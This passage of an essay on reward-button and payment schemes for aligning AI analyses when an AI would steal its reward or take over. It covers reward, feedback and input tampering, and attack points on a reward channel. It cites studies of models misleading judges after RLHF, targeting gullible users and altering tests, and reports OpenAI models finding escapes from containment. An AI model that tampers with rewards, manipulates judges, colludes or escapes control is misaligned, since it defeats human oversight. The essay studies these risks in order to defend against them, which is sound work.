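| 4 equal tokens | 1% | 3.901 tokens | 3.92 tokens | Defects |
| 100 equal tokens | 1% | 62.8 tokens | 98 tokens | Defects |

An AI that looks only four tokens ahead prefers theft. To protect 100 tokens, the humans would have to make theft fail more than 37% of the time. If the stream of tokens were endless and the AI's wants unlimited, any chance of successful theft, however small, would tempt it.

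### Whether the AI would trust the promise

Bostrom doubted that the AI would trust its operators. They might change their minds, raise the standard, fail to notice that the AI had done its part, or become incapacitated. He thought these risks combined might exceed the risk of seizing the reward. His scheme also assumes that humans can tell whether the AI's results are in their interest.

Efforts to catch cheating can make the trust problem worse. In Byrnes's $1 billion example, the one-year wait before the button press makes fraud riskier, but it also leaves time for the company to fail or the lawyers to make a mistake before an honest AI gets its reward. An inspection that catches 5% of thefts but wrongly condemns 6% of honest work makes theft relatively more attractive.

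It is also unusually hard for an AI to check a promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says AIs are in a "very vulnerable epistemic position", because humans control so much of what reaches them. Developers can even train false beliefs into a model, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did when they taught copies of o3 invented facts about its grader. The essay *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* (2026) adds that an AI could doubt the worth of a payment it had already received. An AI with no legal right to the money in a bank account could not be sure of its value unless it spent the money immediately. The essay therefore favours payments that arrive quickly and that humans cannot take back. A token given at the end of a task meets those criteria much better than a press promised for next year.

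Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), separates making a promise true from giving the AI evidence that it is true. He expects developers to be able to make promises true fairly easily when the rewards are short-term and stay inside their own laboratory. He is also fairly optimistic about the evidence, because a capable AI is good at working out what is true, and in this case the promise is true. This reasoning applies only to developers who really intend to keep the promise.

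Carlsmith warns that other safety methods damage an AI's trust in developers' offers. Developers stage fake opportunities for misbehaviour and feed models false data, and some people have already made AIs offers that they did not mean to honour. He suggests setting aside one channel of communication that nobody ever uses to deceive the AI. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) similarly aims to let models trust a company's honest offers. An AI that has met many false offers has good reason to discount a real one, so someone judging a reward-based plan should ask which tests the developers also intend to run.

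### Without a chosen utility function

Byrnes's more basic objection is that Bostrom writes as if designers could give an AI whatever utility function they liked, when nobody knows how to do that. He thinks secret tokens could still work, because developers could make an AI want tokens the same way they could make it want button presses, by letting it receive a few. He also thinks Bostrom's account of what might go wrong is still mostly valid. But he considers tokens only marginally better than a button on a wall, even if the keys are divided among several people.

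An AI given a few tokens might learn to want more of them, but it would not learn to want the second one only a hundredth as much as the first. Without that precise fall in value, the AI might resemble the one in the table that steals when it can look four tokens ahead.

*Risk-Averse AIs* offers a more forgiving version. It recommends training AIs so that extra money matters less to them the more they have, and its running example is the utility function

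u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI enormous wealth, and that the AI sees a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which takes about $394. Spread over time, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day. The paper considers a wide range of such curves workable. If 0.000001 replaced 0.01 in the formula, the price would be about $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying for a very capable AI. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the humans completely.

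With the example function, the price of cooperation also falls as the AI becomes more confident that it will be paid. If its confidence rises from 51% to 60%, the price falls to about $179, and at 90% it falls to about $81. At 50% or below, no sum is large enough, because the utility of money never reaches 1.

An AI whose wants level off too quickly creates a different problem. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares a 51% chance of getting $394 for cooperating with a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10. An AI with the paper's example utility function cooperates, but a much more cautious one steals the $10. Bostrom's AI is similarly cautious because it gets nearly everything it wants from one token. It would gain little from seizing power, but it would steal a single poorly secured token.

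The paper also considers paying AIs in "points", a score that humans control, but advises against it despite the low cost. An AI that cares about points might also want something else without limit, such as making paperclips, and could rebel to get it however content it was with its points. Bostrom's tokens have the same weakness, because a bounded desire for tokens makes an AI safe only if it has no strong unbounded desire as well. This is why Byrnes has his developers switch off every other drive first.

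In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce such preferences. They trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, towards the same curve. They wrote a first-person description of an agent with these preferences and gave it to one copy of each model as instructions. They then trained another copy, without the description, to answer as the instructed copy would.

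On questions about gambles with imaginary money, the trained Gemma models roughly matched the instructed copies, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original kind of question.

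The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate reward. Developers can therefore push a model towards the curve, but they cannot yet set the curve's shape reliably. Choices about an imaginary bank account are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real chance to steal.

### Satisfying the AI in advance

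Redwood Research proposes satisfying the AI's existing desires when doing so takes few resources. The developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed benefit and a 99% chance of the thing it wants most among those they can easily provide. They adjust the guaranteed benefit until the AI has no preference between the two, which means it values the benefit at about 99% of the best they could easily give. They then provide the benefit on every task, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. For a reward-seeker, the benefit might be a top score that they record and use to update a copy of the model that they never deploy.

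If all of the AI's unintended desires are cheap ones, it should leave the reward channel alone as long as

p < 0.99 × q

where p is its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed and q is its confidence that the developers will keep paying. With q at 97%, a takeover has to be more than 96% likely to succeed before it is worth trying. With q at 60%, the threshold falls to about 59%. An AI with a 70% chance of success would cooperate with the developers it trusted and turn on the others.

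A satisfied AI gets nearly all of its reward for not being caught misbehaving and only a small bonus for doing the task well. In theory, a pure reward-seeker would work just as hard for the last 1% of the reward. Mallen worries that a real AI might get lazy, for instance by giving up on a program after its tenth failed test. Training it to try harder might make it care less about losing the larger part of the reward, which would undo the protection. A developer who has asked for $1 billion therefore can't assume that satisfying the AI first will leave the rest of the plan unchanged.

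The AI may also have desires that it does not reveal. Mallen imagines an AI whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the 90%, the ambitious part largely determines what the AI does, although the AI still risks losing its reward if it is caught. When Mallen tried his procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences, though in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity. He was unsure how much to believe it. Even a truthful AI might overestimate its chance of taking over, and a lottery with stated odds would not expose that mistake.

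### When force is more reliable than trust

If human reliability stays fixed while the AI's abilities grow, p will eventually exceed 0.99 × q. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that a capable enough reward-seeker, or an AI with similar aims, will then take its reward by force and defend it against human interference. It may do so even if humans need almost no resources to provide the reward. The AI might have 99% of what it wants and no interest in the last 1%, yet still rebel because it doubts that the 99% will continue, and offering it more reward would not remove that doubt.

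The AI has good reasons to doubt that humans would keep their promise to reward it. It would be relying on unpredictable people during a chaotic shift in the balance of power, and they would have to keep honouring the promise after building far more powerful systems. This matters most to an AI that wants its reward to continue for a long time. If humans are 99% likely to keep rewarding it in any given year, the chance that they do so without interruption for 50 years is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). A takeover with a 70% chance of success looks better to an AI that wants the full 50 years.

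The argument is weaker for an AI that wants only a good score on its current task. Its reward is due within minutes or hours, which leaves little time for a broken promise or a takeover. Copies of the AI would also have to work together, although each cares only about its own score. Redwood Research has some doubt that such a modest aim would lead directly to taking over the world, but expects sufficiently capable AIs to find a way to cooperate if they need to.

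Several supporters of paying AIs accept this limit and concentrate on weaker systems. Carlsmith is most optimistic about AIs that are not yet superintelligent. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs whose rebellion would have no more than about a 1% chance of success. At those odds, an AI can do better by accepting a deal than by rebelling, even if it thinks humans will probably break their promise. But the safety of the deal then depends mostly on the AI's weakness, so developers have to measure it again for each more capable model.

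### Rival offers of reward

If a high score is enough to win an AI's cooperation, an outsider or another AI can promise one just as the developers can. Redwood Research describes how an ambitious copy of a model might recruit copies that care only about their own reward, by promising to reward them after a takeover. The recruited copies could believe the promise if the takeover looked likely to succeed, because rewarding them afterwards would take almost none of the winner's resources.

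For an AI with unbounded wants, this could become what Carlsmith calls a "bidding war", in which each side must offer more than the other. An AI is harder to win over if the developers' offer would already give it 99% of what it wants. Even an unlimited rival offer then adds at most 1%, so the AI's choice depends on who is more likely to deliver. If it is 97% confident that the developers will deliver, a rival would have to seem more than 96% likely to do so. But if it gives the developers only an 80% chance of still being in control when the reward is due, a rival with an 85% chance can win it over.

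A rival could gain an AI's help without contacting it. The AI might reason that whoever holds power in future will reward the AIs that helped them, and start helping the likely winner now. Guarding the AI's messages would not prevent this, because no message is needed. The essay on barriers to trade points out that benevolent people or AIs in the future might reward today's AIs whatever they had done. That could also weaken the developers' position, because today's AIs would have less reason to earn a reward now.

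*Risk-Averse AIs* predicts that developers will have an advantage over outsiders, because any secret offer might be a test and an outsider might never pay. Staged bribes could therefore help by making real ones less believable, as long as the AI can still tell which promises come from its developers.

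## Securing the button and the machinery behind it

Bostrom's AI cooperates only if it believes that theft has at least a 2% chance of failing. Whether it has reason to believe this depends on the security of the whole reward channel, because one weak point is enough for theft to succeed.

### From a human judgement to a stored number

In the $1 billion example, the reward channel starts at a bank. The developers withdraw the money, and their lawyers and accountants spend a year looking for foul play. If they find none, someone presses the reward button. A sensor detects the press and sends a signal to a computer, where a program converts the signal into a number and stores it. The learning algorithm reads the number and adjusts the AI's value function.

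Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sort reward tampering by the part of this process that the agent changes. A simplified version of their model has two equations:

o = O(s; φ)

r = R(o; θ)

Here s is the true state of the world, o is the evidence of it that reaches the reward function, and φ is whatever produces that evidence, such as cameras, sensors and reports. The reward function R, with current settings θ, turns o into the reward r. An honest agent raises r by improving s, but a tampering agent can raise it without doing the task by changing θ or φ.

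Reward function tampering changes θ or overwrites the program's output. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world where the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward settings start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. Visiting a user corrects the settings, but the agent can also flip either one by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximizes reward makes both settings positive and collects everything.

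In feedback tampering, the agent changes the reward function's parameters θ indirectly, by influencing the human feedback that trains the function. This includes avoiding people who would give corrective feedback, as the agent in the grid world can do by walking around the user.

Input tampering changes φ. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite navigation receiver. The fault lets the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

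With a plain reward button, the press is the input, so an AI that steals the button is tampering with an input. Feedback doesn't train the reward function here, but human judgements still set each reward, so manipulating the judges should be grouped with feedback tampering. The $1 billion example has at least six points of attack.

| Point of attack | Kind of tampering | What success gives the AI | What guards it |
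|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and other evidence | Input | A press for money it stole or never made | The withdrawal itself, the one-year wait, records the AI cannot edit |
| Developers, lawyers and accountants | Feedback | A press from people it has fooled or frightened | Independent judges, and protection for the people themselves |
| The button | Input | Presses whenever it likes | A locked room and several keyholders |
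| The link from button to computer | Input | Reward without any press | Signed messages and a separate log of presses |
| The reward program | Reward function | More reward per press, or constant reward | Code the AI cannot change, with several reviewers for every update |
| The memory that holds the number | Reward function | Any number it likes | A separate machine that accepts no instructions from the AI |

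Withdrawing $1 billion is an excellent way to check that the money exists, but it protects only against false reports. An attack near the end of the reward channel, such as one on the memory, bypasses every earlier defence, and fewer people are there to notice it.

Developers can at least test the later steps thoroughly. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function takes a string of bits as its input, so anyone with access to the program can give it any input and see the result. Engineers can test it on a thousand genuine presses and a thousand forgeries and count the mistakes. They can't test the evidence this way, because they can't create a thousand worlds in which an AI did or did not break the law and then see what the auditors would report.

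Security also depends on whether the AI and the reward function rely on the same evidence. An agent that falsifies its only camera blinds itself, which gives it some reason to leave the camera alone. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears when the reward function has its own camera. The $1 billion AI needs accurate accounts to run its business, so falsifying them would make the business harder to run. If the auditors read a separate set, the AI can falsify that set without this drawback. Auditors would do better to take their figures from the working accounts and check them against the bank's records.

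### What the channel has to guarantee

People who rely on a reward function assume, often without saying so, that certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function as causing such a condition to fail. Writing the conditions down is therefore a sensible first step in securing a reward channel. The four conditions for a reward button are that every reward follows from a human decision, the signal arrives unaltered, an earned reward actually arrives, and the AI has no access to its own code or reward memory.

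Requiring a human decision mostly means controlling the room and the staff. The button must be in a locked room with a record of everyone who enters and no robot or motor that the AI could operate. It should have no remote control, even for the convenience of engineers. Cleaners, guards and locksmiths who can enter the room become part of the reward channel, and so do the companies that supply them. The developers also need a rule about what counts as a decision, because a tired employee with authorized access might approve whatever appears on a screen without judging it.

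Keeping the signal unaltered is a familiar problem in computer security. The button can attach a cryptographic signature to each message, so the receiving computer can check that the message came from the button and nobody changed it on the way. Each message also needs a serial number, so that the computer does not count an old press twice. The developers then also have to keep the signing key secret and trust the makers of the chips and software at both ends. A cheap additional check is to keep a paper log of presses and compare it with the memory. If people pressed the button 14 times and the memory holds 15 rewards, something has gone wrong, though the comparison reveals the extra reward only after the AI has received it.

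Delivering earned rewards requires backup power, a spare button, deputies for keyholders who fall ill, and a contract that survives bankruptcy or a change of management. These provisions matter for security because missed rewards make theft more attractive, and Bostrom's scheme tolerates a risk of at most about 1.98% per token.

Precautions against theft can use up this margin. If a false alarm led the humans to destroy Bostrom's secret keys, the AI would lose rewards it could still have earned. One false alarm per hundred payments would account for about half of the 1.98%. Suspending payment during an investigation and paying in full afterwards would be safer, provided the keys stay out of reach in the meantime.

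The AI's own code and memory are the hardest to close off, because the AI has to run on them. The reward program must write a number somewhere, and the learning algorithm must read that number and change the AI in response, so the barrier has to separate parts that constantly exchange data. Developers can put the reward program and the learning algorithm on separate machines and give every program only the permissions it needs. They should also stop the AI from reading the code, because software contains mistakes and an AI that can read the code is more likely to find them.

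Suppliers are a particular problem because they provide much of the software and change it often. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to substitute its own update, which fixes its reward at the maximum. Developers therefore have to verify each update before installing it, including updates to the operating system and security tools.

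### The access that real work requires

The button and the machinery behind it would be easier to secure if the AI had no contact with the outside world. But the $1 billion job requires a bank account, an email address and the ability to hire people, and the AI could hire someone who works in the building where the button is.

If an AI is isolated, its developers only have to guard the boundary around it. Once it has money and a network connection, they have to guard the reward channel against everyone the AI could pay, trick or persuade. This is a far larger task, and it grows with the AI's business. With $100,000, the AI can hire a few contractors, but by the time it is halfway to its target, it could buy a company that supplies the laboratory.

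Developers can reduce this conflict by separating the AI's work from its reward. The business should share no passwords, staff, suppliers or machines with the reward channel, and people can check payments above a certain size before they leave the account. Each check slows the AI, however, and a person who reviews thousands of payments a day will not review them well. Developers could also seal the AI and its operator in a room, but then the AI could not run a business.

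A programming job creates a more direct conflict, because developers who ask the AI to improve their training software are asking it to edit part of its own reward channel. They can have people review every change, but it is very difficult to reliably spot any harmful change in code written by a much better programmer. It would be simpler to bar the AI from working on the reward software and accept slower progress there.

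### Dividing the button among several people

Developers can require several people to approve a reward instead of trusting one person with the button. An M-of-N scheme has N keyholders and delivers the reward if at least M of them agree. Developers can enforce this cryptographically, for example by splitting a secret key into five shares so that any three recover the key but any two reveal nothing about it.

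Suppose that each keyholder has a probability p of having fallen under the AI's control, independently of the others. The chance of a false press is the chance that at least M of them have:

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of N. If a press requires three of five keyholders and p = 5%, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Including the cases where four or five are compromised raises the total to about 0.12%. With a single keyholder, the chance of a false press would be 5%.

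Requiring more approvals makes theft harder but makes the delivery of earned rewards less reliable. The last column below assumes that each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of being ill, unreachable or otherwise unable to approve an earned press.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance of a false press | Chance that an earned press fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
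| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With these figures, requiring three approvals is a reasonable compromise. Requiring four would make it nearly hopeless to win over enough keyholders, but the AI would then go unrewarded 8% of the time, which would give it more reason to look for a way around them.

These numbers depend heavily on independence. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a weakness that all five keyholders share, such as the same faulty approval device or the same corrupt manager. The chance of a false press is then

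0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, some eighteen times higher than before. Better vetting of individuals would barely help. Halving each person's risk to 2.5% lowers the total only to about 2.0%, while halving the risk of a shared weakness lowers it to about 1.1%. The developers should therefore choose keyholders who work for different organisations, use different equipment and don't depend on one another for their jobs.

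The keyholders' most likely shared weakness is the evidence they rely on. If all five read the same false audit report, the AI gets five sincere approvals without controlling any of them. At least some of the keyholders need to check the work themselves, using separate sources, which makes the scheme slower and more expensive than just collecting five signatures.

The arithmetic suggests one reason Byrnes expects so little from dividing the keys. All five keyholders are human, so they share a vulnerability to an AI that can manipulate people in general.

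Dividing the keys also protects only the decision to press the button. After the third approval, a single signal goes to a single program, and anyone able to change that program could bypass the keyholders. The reward program should therefore check the approvals itself, and the developers should require several people to approve changes to its code. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* describes such a rule at OpenAI, where several people must approve access to sensitive resources and any new code that goes into use.

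### Small risks over many tasks

A security failure that is unlikely in one task can be likely over a whole project. If each task carries an independent chance q of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success over 1,000 tasks is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the developers would have to reduce q to about 1 in 100,000. A company that runs many copies of an AI could get through 1,000 tasks in a day. A single success may be enough, because an AI that once gets its reward by a shortcut learns to value the shortcut.

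A fault in the approval devices doesn't accumulate this way. It is either present or not, so if its probability is 2% at the start, it is still 2% after 1,000 presses. But if the keyholders' independent risks arise afresh with every press, a 0.12% chance per press grows to about 69% over the same period. The shared weakness is therefore the larger risk for a single press, but the independent risks overtake it in the long run. A builder needs to know whether a safety estimate covers one press or many.

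Keyholders who fall under the AI's control may also stay under it. If each person's risk rises unnoticed from 5% to 10%, the chance of a false press with three approvals rises from 0.12% to 0.86%. Three people have to fail together, so that chance grows roughly with the cube of each person's risk. Replacing the keyholders regularly, and checking them again before each term, would keep the individual risk from rising over time.

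All these formulas treat failure as random, although an AI can choose when to act. Suppose that security never fails on nine tasks out of ten, but fails 1% of the time on the tenth, because it falls on a public holiday with few staff on duty. The average is still 1 in 1,000. An AI that waits for the holiday has a 1 in 100 chance every time it tries. Developers should therefore judge the channel by how secure it is on its worst day, and they can learn little about that from a good average over past tasks.

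### How OpenAI contains its models

Laboratories have begun to build defences of this kind, although mainly to keep models away from the internet and other companies' computers. OpenAI strengthened its defences after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. The company's network controls follow the same principle as divided keys, since they are designed so that one compromised job or service does not by itself open a path to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that many jobs shared and cut back permanent access rights, which should reduce the risk of a shared weakness.

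By the autumn, OpenAI was training its most capable models offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to test the new barriers. The tests exposed ways out of reinforced virtual machines and routes to the internet that human engineers had overlooked when they built the barriers to contain its models. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. These findings are a good reason to test a reward channel with an AI at least as capable as the one that will be trained with it.

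Other measures are intended for when the barriers fail. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in August, a likely breach of a critical boundary triggers an alert to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

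*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, describes Control Room, OpenAI's central system for carrying out a halt. The monitors send Control Room the identity of a suspicious job. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computer running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. Halting a job can take up to 35 seconds because the computers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again.

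The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction, which may be well after the misbehaviour began. An AI that can write to its reward memory could do so in a moment, so a halt would come too late to prevent the false reward. It could still prevent later actions, such as the AI sending out a copy of itself. Developers could then undo the false reward's effect on the AI's values by restoring a version saved before the tampering. This only works if somebody notices the tampering, and if the AI had been learning on the job for a year, it might mean losing months of experience.

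OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines these measures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, the model has no live internet connection, and the system automatically pauses its work if it reaches the internet anyway. Employees can later use it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

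Today's language models mostly receive their rewards in training, so OpenAI can apply its strictest isolation while the reward channel is in use and relax it when the model starts real work. Byrnes's AI would be rewarded for work in the real world, so it would need internet access like a released model at the same time as its reward channel needed the protection given to a research model.

Isolating the model also does not protect its reward. In programming tasks, the reward often depends on tests that run on the program the model has written. If those tests are in the isolated environment with the model, it can alter them without leaving that environment, and two of the models that Redwood Research trained did learn to pass by altering tests. Developers therefore need a second barrier, inside the first, that separates the model from the tests and the scoring program. OpenAI says it is also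 training models not to exploit weaknesses in their graders, which targets the models' inclination to cheat but does not remove the weaknesses.

OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would let the defences improve along with the attackers, but an AI guard that wants the same button press as the AI it guards could gain by helping it take control of the button. Byrnes raises a similar problem with a scheme in which two copies of an AI debate each other and the more convincing one gets a press. He expects the copies to cooperate in taking control of the buttons, since both would gain. The guards would need different motives, which the developers would have to create by some method other than the reward button.

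### Standards for judging a design

An agreed standard would help in assessing a proposal's security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies models by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

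For cybersecurity, the Critical level includes a model that can devise and carry out a completely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the framework's promise to "halt further development" at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework is voluntary, although the European Union's AI Act requires leading laboratories to have such a policy. In November 2026, OpenAI rated two of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity, EconoTimes reported. A well-defended reward channel is the kind of target in the Critical definition, so ordinary good security practice is no longer enough to support the security assumption for models like these.

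The policies of other companies deal mostly with a different kind of theft, that of model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found provisions for protecting weights in 11 of the policies. Such protection helps to prevent an AI from sending out copies of itself. It does not protect the button, the wire or the reward memory, so a developer could meet a strict standard for weights while leaving the scoring program open to the model.

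Common standards for the rest are at an early stage. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially risks that arise during development. AISI plans to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not intend to impose requirements.

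Without a standard, developers can be asked to make the safety argument themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring laboratories to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexities that are hard to foresee. A safety case for a reward button would need evidence for every row of the table of attacks, an estimate of the weaknesses those rows share, and a figure for how often the AI would not receive a reward it had earned.

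A security case would also need an expiry date. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents improve, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Byrnes likewise treats security measures as a way to delay escape. A sound case for one model is therefore no evidence that a much stronger successor would be secure, even if the locks, keys and keyholders are the same.

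## Protecting the people who give the reward from manipulation

Locks, signatures and logs protect a decision to press the reward button only after someone has made it. An AI that can influence the decision does not need to tamper with the reward channel. The log will record a genuine press by an authorised person, even if the AI deceived that person into pressing the button.

Developers can't treat all influence as an attack, because they want the AI to explain its work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to think them over. Manipulation gets around people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Because the distinction depends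 on the method rather than the result, an AI that wins approval for a bad plan through honest argument has not manipulated anyone, although its developers still end up with a bad plan. Coercion is separate because it forcibly restricts people's choices.

A reward channel needs judges who know what the AI has done, can decide freely, and still want what they wanted when they set the task. An AI could undermine any of these conditions.

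| What the AI does to the judge | How it might look in the $1 billion example | What could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives the judge about the work | False accounts hide the fact that the AI cheated its customers | The missing facts |
| Pressures or bribes the judge | An accomplice threatens the judge's family or offers a share of the profits | Protection, or a decision by someone whom the AI cannot reach |
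| Changes the judge's wishes | After months of friendly reports, the judge feels that the AI deserves its reward whatever it did | A comparison with what the judge wanted at the start |

A deceived judge who learned the facts would regret giving the reward. A judge under threat already knows the facts and needs safety instead. Judges whose wishes the AI has changed are the hardest to help, because they know the facts, act freely and see nothing to report. Their colleagues can't assume that the AI caused every change of mind, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

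### Waiting a year before the press

In Byrnes's $1 billion example, lawyers and accountants spend a year checking for law-breaking or "any other funny business", a term the developers leave undefined. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that the wait would also give the police or the public time to expose less obvious problems.

The wait should work well against ordinary fraud. Cheated customers complain, unpaid suppliers sue, and banks and tax offices ask questions. Few of these people would know they were helping to judge an AI, and the AI would struggle to deceive or silence them all.

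How much the wait helps depends on how visible the problem is. If a hidden problem has a chance h of coming to light in any month, the chance that it does so within m months is

1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

If h is 5%, the chance is about 46% after one year and 71% after two. If h is 1%, it is 11% after one year. An AI that can estimate these chances will prefer schemes that are hard to notice, such as tiny overcharges or damage that takes several years to appear.

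The wait does little to protect a judge under threat, because the threat can last all year. It also gives the AI another twelve months to manipulate the judges unless they cut off contact with it. Byrnes does not claim that the wait solves these problems, since his example assumes that the AI cannot yet threaten or manipulate the judges. The lawyers and accountants check what the AI has done to everybody else, so only the security assumption protects the judges, who read their report.

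Leaving foul play undefined, instead of writing a rule, gives the AI no wording to search for loopholes, but it also makes a few people's opinions the obvious target. If those people gradually become more lenient, nobody can point to a clause they have broken. The AI has a good excuse to talk to them, because they have told it to ask about doubtful cases in advance. It could begin with harmless requests and cite each approval in support of the next request.

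The safeguard fails for work that people cannot check. Byrnes considers promising the AI a button press in exchange for a better plan for aligning AI. People can't test such a plan by withdrawing money from a bank account or waiting for cheated customers to complain. He expects the AI could produce a plan that convinces him but doesn't work, and he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, strongly disagree about what a good plan would look like. In the formula above, h is close to zero if nobody can recognise the flaw, so a longer wait barely helps. The flaw might become obvious only when developers used the plan on a more powerful AI, which could be too late.

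Some people are more hopeful because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A bank balance is easy to check, for example, and developers could test parts of an alignment plan on weaker models. But they cannot test in advance whether the plan will still work on an AI more capable than any yet built, which is its central claim.

### Models trained on human approval

An AI can learn to mislead its judges without planning to deceive them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines how this training affects answers that people find hard to check.

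The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, with a bonus for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

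Training the model made judges approve more of its answers but hardly improved them. On the reading task, judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a different reward model, based on the public's ratings of chatbots, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests judges tended to try. The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's than on the original's, so laziness does not explain the result.

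Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The study's main limitation is that judges had little time. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so judges with more time could have found them. In an alignment plan, people might not be able to establish a correct answer for comparison even with extra time.

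Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the model acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem.

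This is a serious concern for a panel of judges, because an AI could treat most of them honestly and manipulate the one who is easiest to influence. But another language model simulated the users, and the researchers told it which ones to make gullible. The study shows that training can find a weakness if one exists, but not how common such weaknesses are among real judges.

There is less direct evidence about changes in what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make their value judgements for them or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written for them.

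In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average, so a model trained on such ratings could learn to encourage this dependence. The researchers usually could not observe whether anyone's values had changed, so these figures measure the opportunity for harm more than the harm.

### Experiments on persuasion

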